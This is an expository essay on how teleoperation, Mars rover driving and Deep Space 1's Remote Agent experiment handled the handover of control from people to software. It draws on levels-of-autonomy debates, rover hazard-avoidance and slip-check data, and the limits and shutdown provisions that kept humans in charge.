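# How teleoperated fields decided when to grant machines autonomy

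## Teleoperation, supervisory control and levels of autonomy

In teleoperation, a person continuously controls a distant machine, watching its sensors and commanding its movements. Bomb technicians use it to handle explosives from behind cover, surgeons to work through cuts too small for a hand, mining companies to keep drivers out of dangerous tunnels, and space agencies to work where nobody can go. In all of these fields, people later gave parts of the work to software, piecemeal and in different orders. Each time, somebody had to judge that the machine was ready for the task and should be given it. Companies that run AI agents (systems built on an AI model that act through software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) now face a similar judgement.

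*Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* (1987), by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, dates the first modern teleoperated arms to about 1945. At Argonne National Laboratory, the engineer Goertz built mechanical linkages that let a person outside a sealed "hot cell" handle the radioactive material inside. Motors soon replaced the linkages, and with closed-circuit television the operator could work from any distance. The US Navy and offshore oil companies then put such arms on submersibles to replace divers. *Vehicle Teleoperation Interfaces* (Fong and Thorpe, 2001) describes teleoperated vehicles, including a cable-controlled submersible that the Navy used to recover an atomic bomb in 1966 and the Soviet rover Lunokhod 1, which covered 10,540 metres of the Moon in eleven months.

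### The loop, and what delay does to it

To fetch a wrench from the sea floor with an undersea vehicle's arm, the operator watches the video, moves the arm with a hand controller, and continuously corrects its motion until the wrench is in the basket. This kind of direct control suits work that needs human decisions from moment to moment, over a link that carries a lot of data with little delay. Even on a good link, Fong and Thorpe report, remote drivers commonly lose track of their surroundings, misjudge the vehicle's tilt and miss obstacles.

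Now put the arm on the Moon. A signal that travels there and back through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds, so the operator sees where the arm used to be. Anyone who keeps correcting what is on the screen will correct errors that are already gone, and the arm will swing past the wrench. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators hit on the same remedy without instruction, which he called "move-and-wait": make a small movement blind, stop until the picture catches up, then move again. They did it so regularly that he could predict how long a task would take. Roughly,

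T ≈ T₀ + N × (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N the number of waits, d the delay and r a short reaction time. A fetch that takes 6 seconds on a live picture, and needs fifteen waits at a delay of 3.5 seconds, comes to about a minute.

Ferrell's device could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that followed the operator's own arm and hand in all six directions of movement and rotation. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running videotape from one recorder to a second one beside it. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate with a hole over a peg, in 360 trials, half of them with the delay. All three adopted move-and-wait without being told about it. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times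 as long.

Black timed three parts of each task: getting the object, transporting it and positioning it. Positioning took a larger share of the total under delay, because fine alignment needs many small moves and the operator has to wait after each one. A tight hole in the plate was clearly harder than a generous one under delay, but made little difference with a live picture. The students also had trouble holding still while they waited, since breathing alone was enough to shift the arm. The study was small, with three students and one length of delay, and Black noted that the factor of ten applies to a delay of 3.5 seconds and would change with another. Still, the pattern agrees with Ferrell's finding that delay hurts most at the moment of contact.

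Adding a sense of touch did not solve the problem of delay. Sheridan explains that if the arm's contact forces push back on the operator's hand several seconds late, they disturb the hand that is steering and make the system unstable. Prediction worked better. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, laid a computed "predictor" over slow video or sonar pictures, and in simulation people got good control in conditions that otherwise made it practically impossible. Sheridan describes a similar display for arms, in which a stick figure drawn over the late picture shows where the arm should be by now, saving several rounds of moving and waiting. Delay therefore gave engineers a strong reason to hand work to a computer, but they could instead help the operator keep steering.

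### Supervisory control

In *IEEE Spectrum*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) instead proposed a remote unit under computer control for work on the Moon and beyond, able to make limited decisions and "supervised from home base". In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer closes the control loop and carries out the commands. For example, the operator sends "grasp the wrench" once. A computer beside the arm reads the arm's sensors and drives its motors with no delay between them, then sends back the result. In the formula above, N drops from the number of small corrections to the number of commands.

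In SUPERMAN, the system described in Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine performed the well-defined subtasks. In a sample program for taking a nut off a bolt, the operator steered the gripper onto the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The computer then closed the gripper, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the computer let go, went back and turned again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could take over at any point by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

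Supervisory control also helps when there is no delay. Sheridan counts among the early reasons for it that a grasped object can slip, or an arm can hit something, before a distant person can react. He adds that one person can supervise many machines. But the machine has to be able to reach its small goals "while keeping itself safe", as Fong and Thorpe put it, and the operator's job shifts from steering towards monitoring and diagnosis, which creates problems with attention and skill.

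Fong and Thorpe use "teleoperation" for everything from manual to supervisory control, and other writers call the same range "telerobotics". The narrow sense of "teleoperation" is more useful for asking what people handed over, because it marks the point at which the computer starts to close the loop. In "supervised autonomy", a machine performs a task by itself while a person watches or reviews it and can stop or correct it. The boundary between supervised autonomy and supervisory control is loose.

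### The ten levels

Many arrangements are possible between steering every movement and giving one order. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) listed ten of them in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their arms. Most later scales of "levels of autonomy", numbered grades for how a person and a machine divide a task, derive from their list. It follows in the short form most people know, with the wrench added.

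| Level | What the computer does | Fetching the wrench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator chooses a grip and drives the arm |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen shows every grip the arm could use |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three grips |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one grip |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The arm moves after the operator presses a button |
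| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The arm moves in ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The arm takes the wrench and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator has to ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | The arm's software settles whether to report |
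| 10 | Selects and does everything, ignoring the person | The operator has no part in it |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to overlook. If the operator is away, the arm waits for approval at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, even though the arm, its software and the wrench may be identical.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) showed that the short form of Sheridan and Verplank's levels leaves out much of the original. Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels as a space of design options. They did not think a fully autonomous undersea robot was within reach, but wanted some of its benefits. Their three-page table had one column for what the human does, another for what the computer does, and arrows between the two. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant full automation of one decision, such as which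 grip to use, not of a whole machine or mission.

### Four functions, one arm

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They separated four functions that a machine can take over (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own level. The wrench arm's cameras and sonar sweep the sea floor on their own and report what they have covered, which is about level 7 for gathering information. Software picks out three objects that might be the wrench, which is level 3 for analysis. It then suggests one grip and leaves the choice to the operator, which is level 4 for deciding. Once the operator starts the grasp, the arm closes, limits its own force, lifts and reports, which is level 7 for acting. The average is a little over 5, which is not the level of any of the four functions. Some of the levels fit only roughly because Sheridan and Verplank wrote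 them for decisions, and a veto, for example, has little relevance to how a camera gathers information.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the functions separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a test of different ways to divide a dynamic control task between people and a computer. Performance was significantly worse when the human and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options reduced people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. An intermediate level of automation can therefore produce worse performance than the levels on either side of it, so performance does not always improve as automation increases.

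### What a machine can do and what it may do

People commonly use "autonomy" for two different things, which Johnson and colleagues call self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can work without help. A Roomba, for example, can vacuum a room unaided. Self-directedness is how free a machine is from outside control. Johnson and colleagues' example of low self-directedness is a Mars rover that NASA's engineers controlled closely. In plainer words, self-sufficiency is capability and self-directedness is autonomy. A third term, authority, is the right to start, approve or stop an action, and a person or an institution has to grant it.

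Suppose the wrench arm can find, grip and lift a wrench without help, but its owner still requires an operator to press a button before each grasp. The arm is capable of the whole job but has very little autonomy, because the operator keeps the authority to proceed (the explicit approval a machine needs before its next step). The owner could drop this requirement without changing the grasping software, and better engineering would not by itself settle whether to drop it. Capability doesn't always come first, since an owner in a hurry can drop the requirement before the arm grasps reliably. Johnson and colleagues see the usual order, with capability first, in the history of military drones, where engineers first worked on stable flight and only then asked, "What am I willing to let the UAV do autonomously?"

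The US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, defined autonomy as a capability that lets "a particular action of a system" be automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing (quoted in Bornstein, 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*). This definition does not distinguish capability from autonomy, but it is careful to limit its scope to particular actions. The boundaries are operating limits, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which people allow a machine to act by itself.

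### The dispute over levels

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the ten levels form an order at all. At level 3, the software shows the operator three grips. If it started with forty, it has discarded thirty-seven that the operator will never see, and it is hard to say that it has less power than a program that picks one grip from a list the operator can see in full. They also point out that a machine's grade depends on how the task is defined. In the Urban Challenge, a US military contest for driverless cars, some entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Those cars were semi-autonomous if the task was driving in town, but fully autonomous if it was following an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is defined narrowly enough.

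Johnson and colleagues mainly object that a level describes the computer and leaves out what the person and the computer need from each other. When an arm that fetches wrenches starts choosing its grip without waiting for a request, its level rises, but the operator can no longer steer the choice or see the alternatives. The level doesn't show whether the two now fetch wrenches better together. Johnson and colleagues propose that the designer list, for each step, what the human depends on the computer for (its reasons, confidence and progress) and what the computer depends on the human for (approval, constraints and preferences). They argue from examples, without testing their method against the levels, so their case against a single number is stronger than their case for the replacement.

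The Defense Science Board reached a similar view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and found them "not particularly helpful" to design, and even "counter-productive", because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its work with the operator. The levels also suggested that a vehicle could run at one level for an entire mission. The board wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly, and to expect the allocation to change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved. But the task force also thought that the armed forces made too little use of automation that already worked, such as automatic landing and the return to base after a lost radio link.

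Defenders of levels can reply that the fault lies in giving one number to a whole machine, which the 2000 revision had already stopped doing. Johnson and colleagues object that four numbers still don't describe dependence, and they see little value in the levels "other than as a labeling mechanism". But labels help distinguish rules such as "the operator must press a button" and "the operator has ten seconds to object", and after an accident somebody will want to know which one was in force. The levels are a decent vocabulary for that when applied to one function of one task. Sheridan never seems to have wanted much more from them, and in 2000 he remarked with surprise that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". People still take levels seriously, and surgical robots and AI agents now have their own scales, whose grades do not match these ten or each other.

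In telemedicine or disaster response, the purpose of remote control is often to let a person see and act somewhere else in real time, so replacing the person with software would defeat the purpose. The ladder is also misleading because it makes remote control look like unfinished autonomy. The website of Robin Murphy's book *Robotics Through Science Fiction* traces this view to the 1960s, when a person stayed in the loop because the programming was too hard.

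### Five questions for every field

Even a carefully defined level of autonomy describes only the outcome of a decision. Five questions are needed to compare how bomb squads, surgeons, mining companies and space agencies reached their decisions.

- What did people hand over? For the wrench arm the answer might be the grasp and the lift, but not the choice of object.
- On what evidence? This could be a count of successful grasps in a tank, or a checkout, which is a planned first trial in real operation under close watch.
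- By whose decision? The operator on shift, the company, a customer and a regulator have different things to lose, and the maker of the arm is seldom a neutral judge of it.
- Within which limits? The owner may allow automatic grasping only in clear water, well away from pipelines and divers.
- How could they take it back? Part of the answer is the fallback, what the machine does when something goes wrong: it may stop, retreat or call a person. The other part is the withdrawal of autonomy, the return of a task to closer human control after a failure or a change of conditions, and that needs an operator who can still fetch a wrench by hand.

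## Mars rovers: choosing for each drive how far the rover steers itself

Ferrell's operators learned to move and wait with delays of seconds, but on Mars the delay is minutes. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, put the round trip of a radio signal at 8 to 42 minutes. A fetch with fifteen waits, which takes about a minute when the delay is 3.5 seconds, would take 2 to 10.5 hours, assuming operators could contact the rover at any time. However, the ground antennas that NASA uses for distant spacecraft have crowded schedules, and Maimone (2009), in *Planetary Rover Systems*, reports that operators normally send one set of commands a day. At that rate, the fetch would take about two weeks.

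The rover drivers, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), therefore write a program for a whole sol, or Martian day. The rover carries it out alone and sends back pictures that the drivers use to plan the next one. The delay leaves no real alternative to this arrangement, called supervisory control, but the drivers can still choose who picks the path. They can plan every arc and turn in advance, or they can name a destination and let the rover find its own way around the rocks. They have made this choice for each drive, and often several times within one drive. Until 2021 they mostly chose to plan the path themselves.

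### Sojourner

The first Mars rover to drive, Sojourner, weighed 11.5 kilograms and landed in July 1997. Shishko and Matijevic, in *Summary of Results from the Risk Management program for the Mars Microrover*, call it a low-cost, high-risk technology demonstration. It was also the first spacecraft that could steer itself on the ground, although it had very little information about the terrain. It projected five stripes of laser light ahead and measured at most 20 points from each pair of images.

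Sojourner's operators hardly used its ability to steer itself. *Experiences with operations and autonomy of the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* (Mishkin, Morrison and colleagues, 1998) reports that the rover met all its primary and extended objectives within 30 sols. Biesiadecki and colleagues, citing the same paper, say that the team greatly underused the autonomy, partly because it was cautious about operations in general. So the operators preferred to steer even on a mission that NASA had set up to take risks. Their caution probably made little difference to how far the rover went, since it drove 104 metres in 83 sols, all of it near the lander. But it left the next team with hardly any experience of autonomous driving on Mars.

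### How Spirit and Opportunity avoided rocks

Spirit and Opportunity landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004, each required to cover at least 600 metres in 90 sols. Their drivers had four main ways to move them, which differed greatly in speed.

| Mode | What the rover does | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Directed ("blind") driving | Follows the drivers' path and estimates its position from the turning of its wheels | Up to 124 m/h |
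| Hazard avoidance ("AutoNav") | Maps the ground ahead and picks its own path around obstacles | 10 to 36 m/h |
| Visual odometry | Compares pictures from before and after each short step to measure how far it really moved | Up to 10 m/h |
| Hazard avoidance with visual odometry | Does both | 6 m/h |

In every mode, the rover also checked its tilt, suspension and motor currents eight times a second and stopped if any of them passed a limit. These checks could detect trouble only after it had started. Hazard avoidance was meant to prevent it, and Biesiadecki and colleagues describe that procedure in eight steps.

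1. The rover chooses a pair of cameras that face its goal, takes a picture with each and shrinks both to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. Software matches the two pictures, throws out doubtful points and places the measured distances on a grid of cells 20 centimetres square.
3. Around each cell it fits a flat disc 2.6 metres across, slightly more than the rover needs to turn on the spot. It compares the disc's tilt, the roughness of the ground and the highest step with preset limits, for example 20 degrees, 7 centimetres and 20 centimetres.
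4. It turns each of the three results into a score and keeps the worst one as the cell's "goodness".
5. It lays dozens of possible paths over the grid, normally 96, and adds up the weighted goodness of the cells that each path touches.
6. It gives extra weight to paths that lead towards the goal and to paths close to the current steering direction.
7. It picks the best path. If even the best scores too low, the rover photographs the ground on its other side and tries again. If nothing passes, the drive ends.
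8. The rover moves along the path, usually by half a metre, and carries on in this way until it reaches the goal, runs out of time or hits an error.

The procedure is very conservative. It treats the rover as a disc, and Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues admit in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that drivers could very often take the vehicle safely through places the software had marked unsafe. The first version treated bumps the size of a baseball pitcher's mound as obstacles, and it stopped Spirit from driving over several of them before JPL sent new software in April 2004.

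It is also limited to measuring shape, so smooth sand passes every test in step 3, however deep it is. People are much better at recognising sand by its look, though not perfect. On one hill, Spirit made no progress on a 16-degree slope, then climbed a 19-degree slope a few metres away with little trouble, and the drivers could see no difference between the two.

### A drive of 70 metres

On these rovers, directed driving was the fastest mode and the riskiest, because the rover never examined the ground before driving onto it. Self-steering was safer but slower, the reverse of the usual picture of autonomy as fast and risky. The top speed of directed driving was about 20 times that of the two autonomous functions together. The rover's only computer ran at 20 MHz and often needed two or three minutes to process one pair of pictures, while the electronics kept drawing power.

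Biesiadecki and colleagues work through a drive of 70 metres on firm, level ground. Power and temperature typically allowed one and a half to two hours of driving per sol. With hazard avoidance all the way, the rover covers 10 to 36 metres per hour, so the drive takes between about two and seven hours. Adding visual odometry brings it to as much as twelve. Only hazard avoidance without visual odometry might fit in the time available, and only on very easy ground. But if the drivers direct the first 50 metres, which takes about 25 minutes, and the rover uses hazard avoidance for the last 20, which takes about an hour, the whole drive takes less than an hour and a half.

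On the best ground, drivers sometimes directed all 70 metres. But farther from the rover, the pictures no longer showed every dangerous rock, and a slight rise 50 metres away could hide several metres of ground behind it. The drivers therefore directed the rover as far as they could tell the path was safe and let it steer itself the rest of the way. On sol 109, Spirit had to cross a local horizon 50 metres away into ground that nobody had seen up close, and it could use its remaining time and energy only by driving with hazard avoidance. Later pictures showed that it had gone around the large rocks. Opportunity also combined the two methods to cover 390 metres in three sols, with 106 metres directed and 284 metres autonomous.

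The drivers' workload on Earth also affected the choice. In the first months, they needed up to ten hours to write a directed drive of 20 to 40 metres. Later they could write one of over 100 metres in two to four hours. Letting the rover choose its own path saved some of this work, but driving time on Mars was usually scarcer than engineers' time on Earth.

Drivers used a different mix of modes on slopes, where wheels slip and the position that a rover computes from its wheel rotations soon becomes wrong. They turned on visual odometry and marked "keep-out zones" around hazards, and the rover would stop before entering one. They could also have turned on hazard avoidance, but this would have roughly halved the distance the rover covered. The drivers on shift chose the mode, within what the mission managers would accept, and they needed special approval for any slope steeper than 25 degrees.

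By August 2005 the two rovers had steered themselves around hazards for about 2.6 of their 10.7 kilometres, or 24%. Over both entire missions the share was about 5%, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). If the two counts use the same definition, nearly all of the self-steering took place in the first two years. The software's good early record evidently did not lead the drivers to rely on it more.

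### The slip check

Opportunity landed on a plain with almost no rocks but many sand ripples. For more than a year the rover crossed the ripples without harm, and its drivers began directing it for long stretches. On sol 446, in April 2005, they commanded 50 metres of directed driving. The rover advanced 2 metres, ran into a ripple and kept turning its wheels until they were more than half buried. The drivers needed five weeks to get it out.

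Hazard avoidance would hardly have helped, since the ripple was not an obstacle by any of its three measures. The rover lacked a way to detect that it had stopped moving, which visual odometry provides. The software compares how far the wheels have turned with how far the rover has moved, as measured from its pictures. Slip is the percentage of the wheel distance that the rover did not travel. At 100% slip, the wheels turn and the rover stays where it is. Running visual odometry all the time would have cut a day's drive to a few tens of metres, but occasional checks shorten it far less. On sol 603, Opportunity had covered 4 metres of a 5-metre blind stretch when such a check measured 44% slip and ended the drive. Maimone puts the recovery time at one day.

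Spirit had a similar pair of drives. On the first, a potato-sized rock jammed in one of its wheels and led to a week of careful manoeuvres. More than 100 sols later, the drivers recognised the same mixture of sand and stones and told the rover to check for slip. It stopped when slip reached 90%, with several rocks about to fall into the wheels, and again the recovery took a day. The comparison is uncontrolled, with only two pairs of drives and sand that was never quite the same. Still, the difference between five weeks and a day is large, and it is easy to see how the slip check produced it.

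The drivers first set the slip limit at 40% on slopes, found that it stopped the rover too often, and raised it until only near-total slip would end a drive.

Here the drivers let the rover stop itself but not choose another route. Even that was very valuable on Mars, where, as Maimone remarks, "there is no kill switch". After an unplanned fault, the rover stayed put in a safe state and waited for instructions. A rover on firm ground can wait for days, so stopping was a much more practical response to uncertainty than it would be for an aircraft.

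### Curiosity's worn wheels and Perseverance's second computer

Curiosity landed in 2012 with a computer more than six times as fast as its predecessors', but it also processed more of each picture, so hazard avoidance still required a pause of about two minutes per step. By April 2022 the rover had driven only 1,116.7 metres in that mode. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, attribute this to several causes that had little to do with the quality of the software, including wheel damage and a science programme that gave priority to sampling.

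Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, removed the main reason for steering from Earth, which was that rovers drove much more slowly when they steered themselves. It has a second computer for images, with a chip that does the stereo matching in hardware, and it can process the next pictures while driving. Its motors now limit its speed, whereas earlier rovers had to wait for their computers. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* that over its first 562 sols the rover averaged 98 metres an hour in hazard avoidance and 113 in directed driving. At those rates, the 70-metre drive takes 43 minutes if the rover steers and 37 if the drivers do.

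JPL nevertheless released the function in stages. After a commissioning phase of 98 sols, the rover spent months in and around Séítah, a field of sand ripples. There the team ran only the mapping half of the software. The rover built hazard maps while following a path sent from Earth, so engineers could see how well the maps represented the ripples before any of its steering depended on them. A bad map could do no damage because the rover wasn't using it. The full function came into routine use when the rover had to retrace its route over ground the team already knew. It covered 2 kilometres in 15 drives, including one of 319.8 metres that was autonomous from start to finish.

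In March 2022 Perseverance's scientists wanted to reach an ancient river delta on the far side of Séítah. The direct route was 2.4 kilometres long and crossed the ripples. A detour to the north was twice as long, but it crossed the kind of ground that the rover's self-driving software had already handled. The planners estimated that the rover would often cover less than 50 metres a day on the direct route and 200 to 250 on the detour, so the project chose the detour. Perseverance drove 5,063.4 metres in 31 sols and steered itself for 94.8% of that distance. The trip took 24 drives, two more than the planners had forecast. Because the team had picked the route to suit the software, the 94.8% is little evidence of how the software would have done among the ripples.

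On a typical day during those weeks, people still directed up to the first 30 metres of driving, set waypoints about every 120 metres after that and marked places to avoid. Before each new drive, an analyst reviewed the latest data and gave a "go" or a "no-go". The only no-go for driving came after a software bug restarted the rover's computer mid-drive. The AI model Claude has since planned some routes, and a program called AEGIS chooses some of the rocks to study.

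Sols 407 to 409 were an exception to the daily review. Working hours on Earth were so out of step with the Martian day that data from one drive arrived too late for planning the next. The drivers extended the route without knowing where on it the rover was, and the rover resumed each time at the leg where it had stopped. It drove 699.9 metres this way. The analyst could only assess the latest drive with data and consider whether anything in it might disrupt the one already under way.

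Later that year, the drivers had to loosen an operating limit. On sol 548, Perseverance stopped at a ripple because a check measured 65.5% slip, above the 60% limit. It had crossed the same ripple four months earlier with much less slip. One wheel was already at the crest, so three sols later the drivers allowed up to 90% for any single measurement. A second check, on average slip over a longer distance, then stopped the rover at 78%. The drivers reviewed the data and reset all the slip limits for loose sand, and on sol 555 the rover crossed the ripple and drove a total of 237 metres. Each attempt had gained a little ground and shown how the rover behaved there, so it was reasonable to relax the limits further.

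### Over 90%, or 75%

By December 2025, Perseverance had driven more than 42.3 kilometres. In *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues write that it drove over 90% of this distance autonomously. That figure is higher than the 75.28% in their table because the table's figure counts only distance driven in the mode in which the rover steers itself around obstacles.

The earlier paper by Verma and colleagues describes 88% of the distance driven up to October 2022 as "autonomously evaluated". Its breakdown by mode adds up to exactly that figure if one includes every mode in which software assessed the ground.

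| Mode | Who picks the path | What the software does about a hazard | To October 2022 | To December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-steering | Rover | Goes around it | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Guarded | People | Stops | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Mapping | People | Records it | 11.4% | 23.4% together with other directed driving |
| Other directed driving | People | Nothing | 12.0% | (included above) |

The later table combines mapping with the rest of the directed driving, but captions in the same paper still count mapping as onboard terrain analysis. For the total share of driving with such analysis to exceed 90%, mapping must account for at least 14 percentage points. In those stretches the rover mapped the ground, then followed the drivers' path regardless of what the map showed. collectSPACE is roughly accurate in saying that the rover used its software "to assess the terrain ahead" for more than 90%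 of the distance.

The 75% figure is the better measure of how much steering people handed over. It hardly changed in three years, while the total distance more than tripled. The drivers seem to have settled on a division of labour instead of working towards full autonomy. On the day it drove farthest, in June 2025, the rover went 411.7 metres and steered itself for 403. On other days people did most of the steering, especially on bad ground. On 11 October 2026, at 45.22 kilometres, the rover passed Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world.

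Some of that bad ground lay on the rim of Jezero Crater, which the rover climbed in late 2024. No Mars rover had used autonomous navigation on slopes above 20 degrees before. The planners expected one hill to be an easy climb because it looked like ground that rovers had often crossed. The soil was much looser, however, and drives repeatedly ended in faults even though the drivers had raised the slip limits. The drivers found a firmer route along the side where rocks were showing, and got the rover there by driving it across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once. They needed no special procedure to take back the steering because they already chose the mode for each drive.

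### Seventy-five metres without features

Near the top, the slip returned to normal, but another safeguard failed. Visual odometry works by finding small features in one picture and searching for them in the next. Between 25 November and 3 December 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so smooth that the software failed 34 times because it found nothing to track. Those failures made up 42% of all its failures up to December 2025. Its success rate over the whole mission was 99.83%, but that average was a poor guide to how it would perform on that ground.

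The first two drives correctly ended in faults, because without a measurement of its movement, the rover could have been digging itself in as Opportunity had. But the same rule would keep stopping the rover as long as the ground stayed smooth. For the third drive, the drivers replaced the standard protection against visual odometry failures with a looser rule that required the measurement to succeed once every 20 metres.

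They chose 20 because, according to the mechanical specifications, the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without any progress. The ground had also been firm on the previous days, so the wheels were unlikely to sink. Failures continued for the first 26 metres of the drive, until the rover reached ground with more texture and the measurements recovered.

As they had before Opportunity was buried, people sent a rover across sand with little feedback about whether it was moving. This time, though, they had worked out how much wheel-spinning the rover could survive and capped the distance it drove blind accordingly. They had fairly good evidence that visual odometry wouldn't work on such ground, but the drive was justified because the cap limited the damage if it failed.

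### Finding its own position

Visual odometry measures movement from one step to the next, and its small errors add up. The farther the rover goes, the less exactly it can place the keep-out zones that people have drawn on orbital maps, so the software enlarges the zones to be safe. One drive during the 2022 traverse ended early because, after 470 metres without a correction, the enlarged zones around two craters had closed the gap between them and left no permissible path. An engineer on Earth then had to compare the rover's pictures with the orbital map and reset its position by hand.

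JPL spent several years developing software that does this comparison on board. It runs on a commercial processor that had served as the radio base for Perseverance's helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers, but its memory has no radiation protection or error correction. Engineers noticed the memory was failing when repeated runs on identical pictures gave slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart. A memory test then found at least 46 bits that could not reliably hold their value.

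The engineers worked around the fault in two ways. New software keeps programs out of parts of the memory with known bad bits. The rover also runs the whole calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two answers agree. At first the answers had to be identical, but the engineers later allowed a difference of nominally 10 centimetres, in case more bits went bad during a run.

On 2 February 2026, after driving itself 159 metres, the rover took five pairs of pictures, turned them into a view from above and matched this against a stored orbital map. The first run failed because of a memory error, but the second and third gave identical answers, which the rover adopted as its new position. Two weeks later, the first two runs agreed. Maimone, Verma and colleagues note that no NASA Mars rover had before relied on an unprotected processor of this kind for a judgement about its own safety.

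Agreement between runs is good evidence that the memory did not corrupt the answer, but no evidence that the match with the map was correct, because the same program would make the same mistake twice if given the same pictures.

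## Spacecraft that plan: onboard planners, target selection and routes written by an AI model

When a rover only steers itself around rocks, people still choose where it goes and when. NASA has also let software decide what a spacecraft does next, which rock it studies and where its route runs. The limits on tilt and slip that protect a self-steering rover are little help with these decisions, because a rover can stay within them and still study the wrong rock.

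### Remote Agent

Operators traditionally control a spacecraft with a sequence, a list of timed commands. In May 1999 NASA tried an alternative on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test new technology. Software called Remote Agent took goals and worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists just two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

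The probe worked out its orbit from pictures of asteroids. A planning program used a model of the spacecraft to identify the pictures needed for this, and got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software. The planner scheduled a turn before each picture to point the camera at the asteroid, and kept total power demand below what the solar panels could supply. A second program, the executive, broke each task into commands and sent them one at a time, while checking that the camera stayed on. A third program compared sensor readings with its own model of the hardware to diagnose failures and suggest repairs. If no repair worked, the executive put the probe into a safe idle state until the planner made a new plan.

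NASA gave Remote Agent control of the ion engine, the camera, navigation, the probe's orientation and some power switches. It could turn the probe only to positions that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. The project also didn't want Remote Agent to switch off the camera after each use, because that would affect temperatures. The developers already planned to simulate some faults by feeding in false readings, including a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, so they kept the camera on by leaving that fault active for the whole test.

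The agent's first prototype was meant to automate as much as possible. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how the design changed once the developers started working with ground operators. The flight version accepted goals, low-level timed commands, or both at once. Operators could tell it that a sensor was faulty and choose how much detail to see about its work, from a simple call for help to raw debugging data.

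The planner worried the spacecraft team most. To reassure the team, the developers ran an identical planner on Earth, fed it data from the probe, and used it to predict what the onboard planner would do. A single command from Earth or from the probe's ordinary fault protection could switch Remote Agent off completely. The developers set Remote Agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than those of the ordinary protection so that it could try to fix a problem first. If it took too long, the ordinary protection would end the experiment and deal with the fault.

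### A shortened series of trials

The developers wanted to begin with a cautious trial and then go on to a full one. Neither took place as planned.

| Trial | Where software made the plan | Ion engine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | On Earth | Not used | Skipped |
| 6 days | On board | About 4 days | Replaced in March 1999 |
| 2 days | On board | Up to 12 hours | Stopped on the second day, with about 70% of the objectives met |
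| 6 hours | On board | Used | Met the remaining 30% |

The project shortened the six-day trial because the probe had to stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. On 6 May, before the experiment had begun, a fault put the probe into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back another week to prepare for the encounter. With one week left, it agreed to skip the 12-hour trial to leave more time for the two-day trial. Bernard and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of the project's confidence in the software, but it is at least as much evidence of a tight calendar.

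On Monday 17 May, the operations team handed over control with a command called RX2DYX01, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*. The planner soon alarmed its developers by undoing and retrying far more of its choices than it had in a ground test the day before, under supposedly identical conditions. They later found that the file of asteroid targets on the probe differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. The developers admitted that their discomfort was a "surprising mirror" of the objections raised by critics of autonomy.

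### The timing fault

Remote Agent should have stopped the ion engine by about seven on Tuesday morning, but the engine was still running. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the probe was healthy and in no apparent danger. Operators used low-level commands to collect information about the problem, then ended the trial.

The executive ran several strands of work at once, and two of them had each ended up waiting for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain how such a fault arises in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A strand checks whether anything new has happened, finds nothing, and goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If the signal comes in the short gap between the check and the sleep, the strand misses it and stays asleep. The remedy is to put both steps in a "critical section", a piece of code that nothing may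 interrupt.

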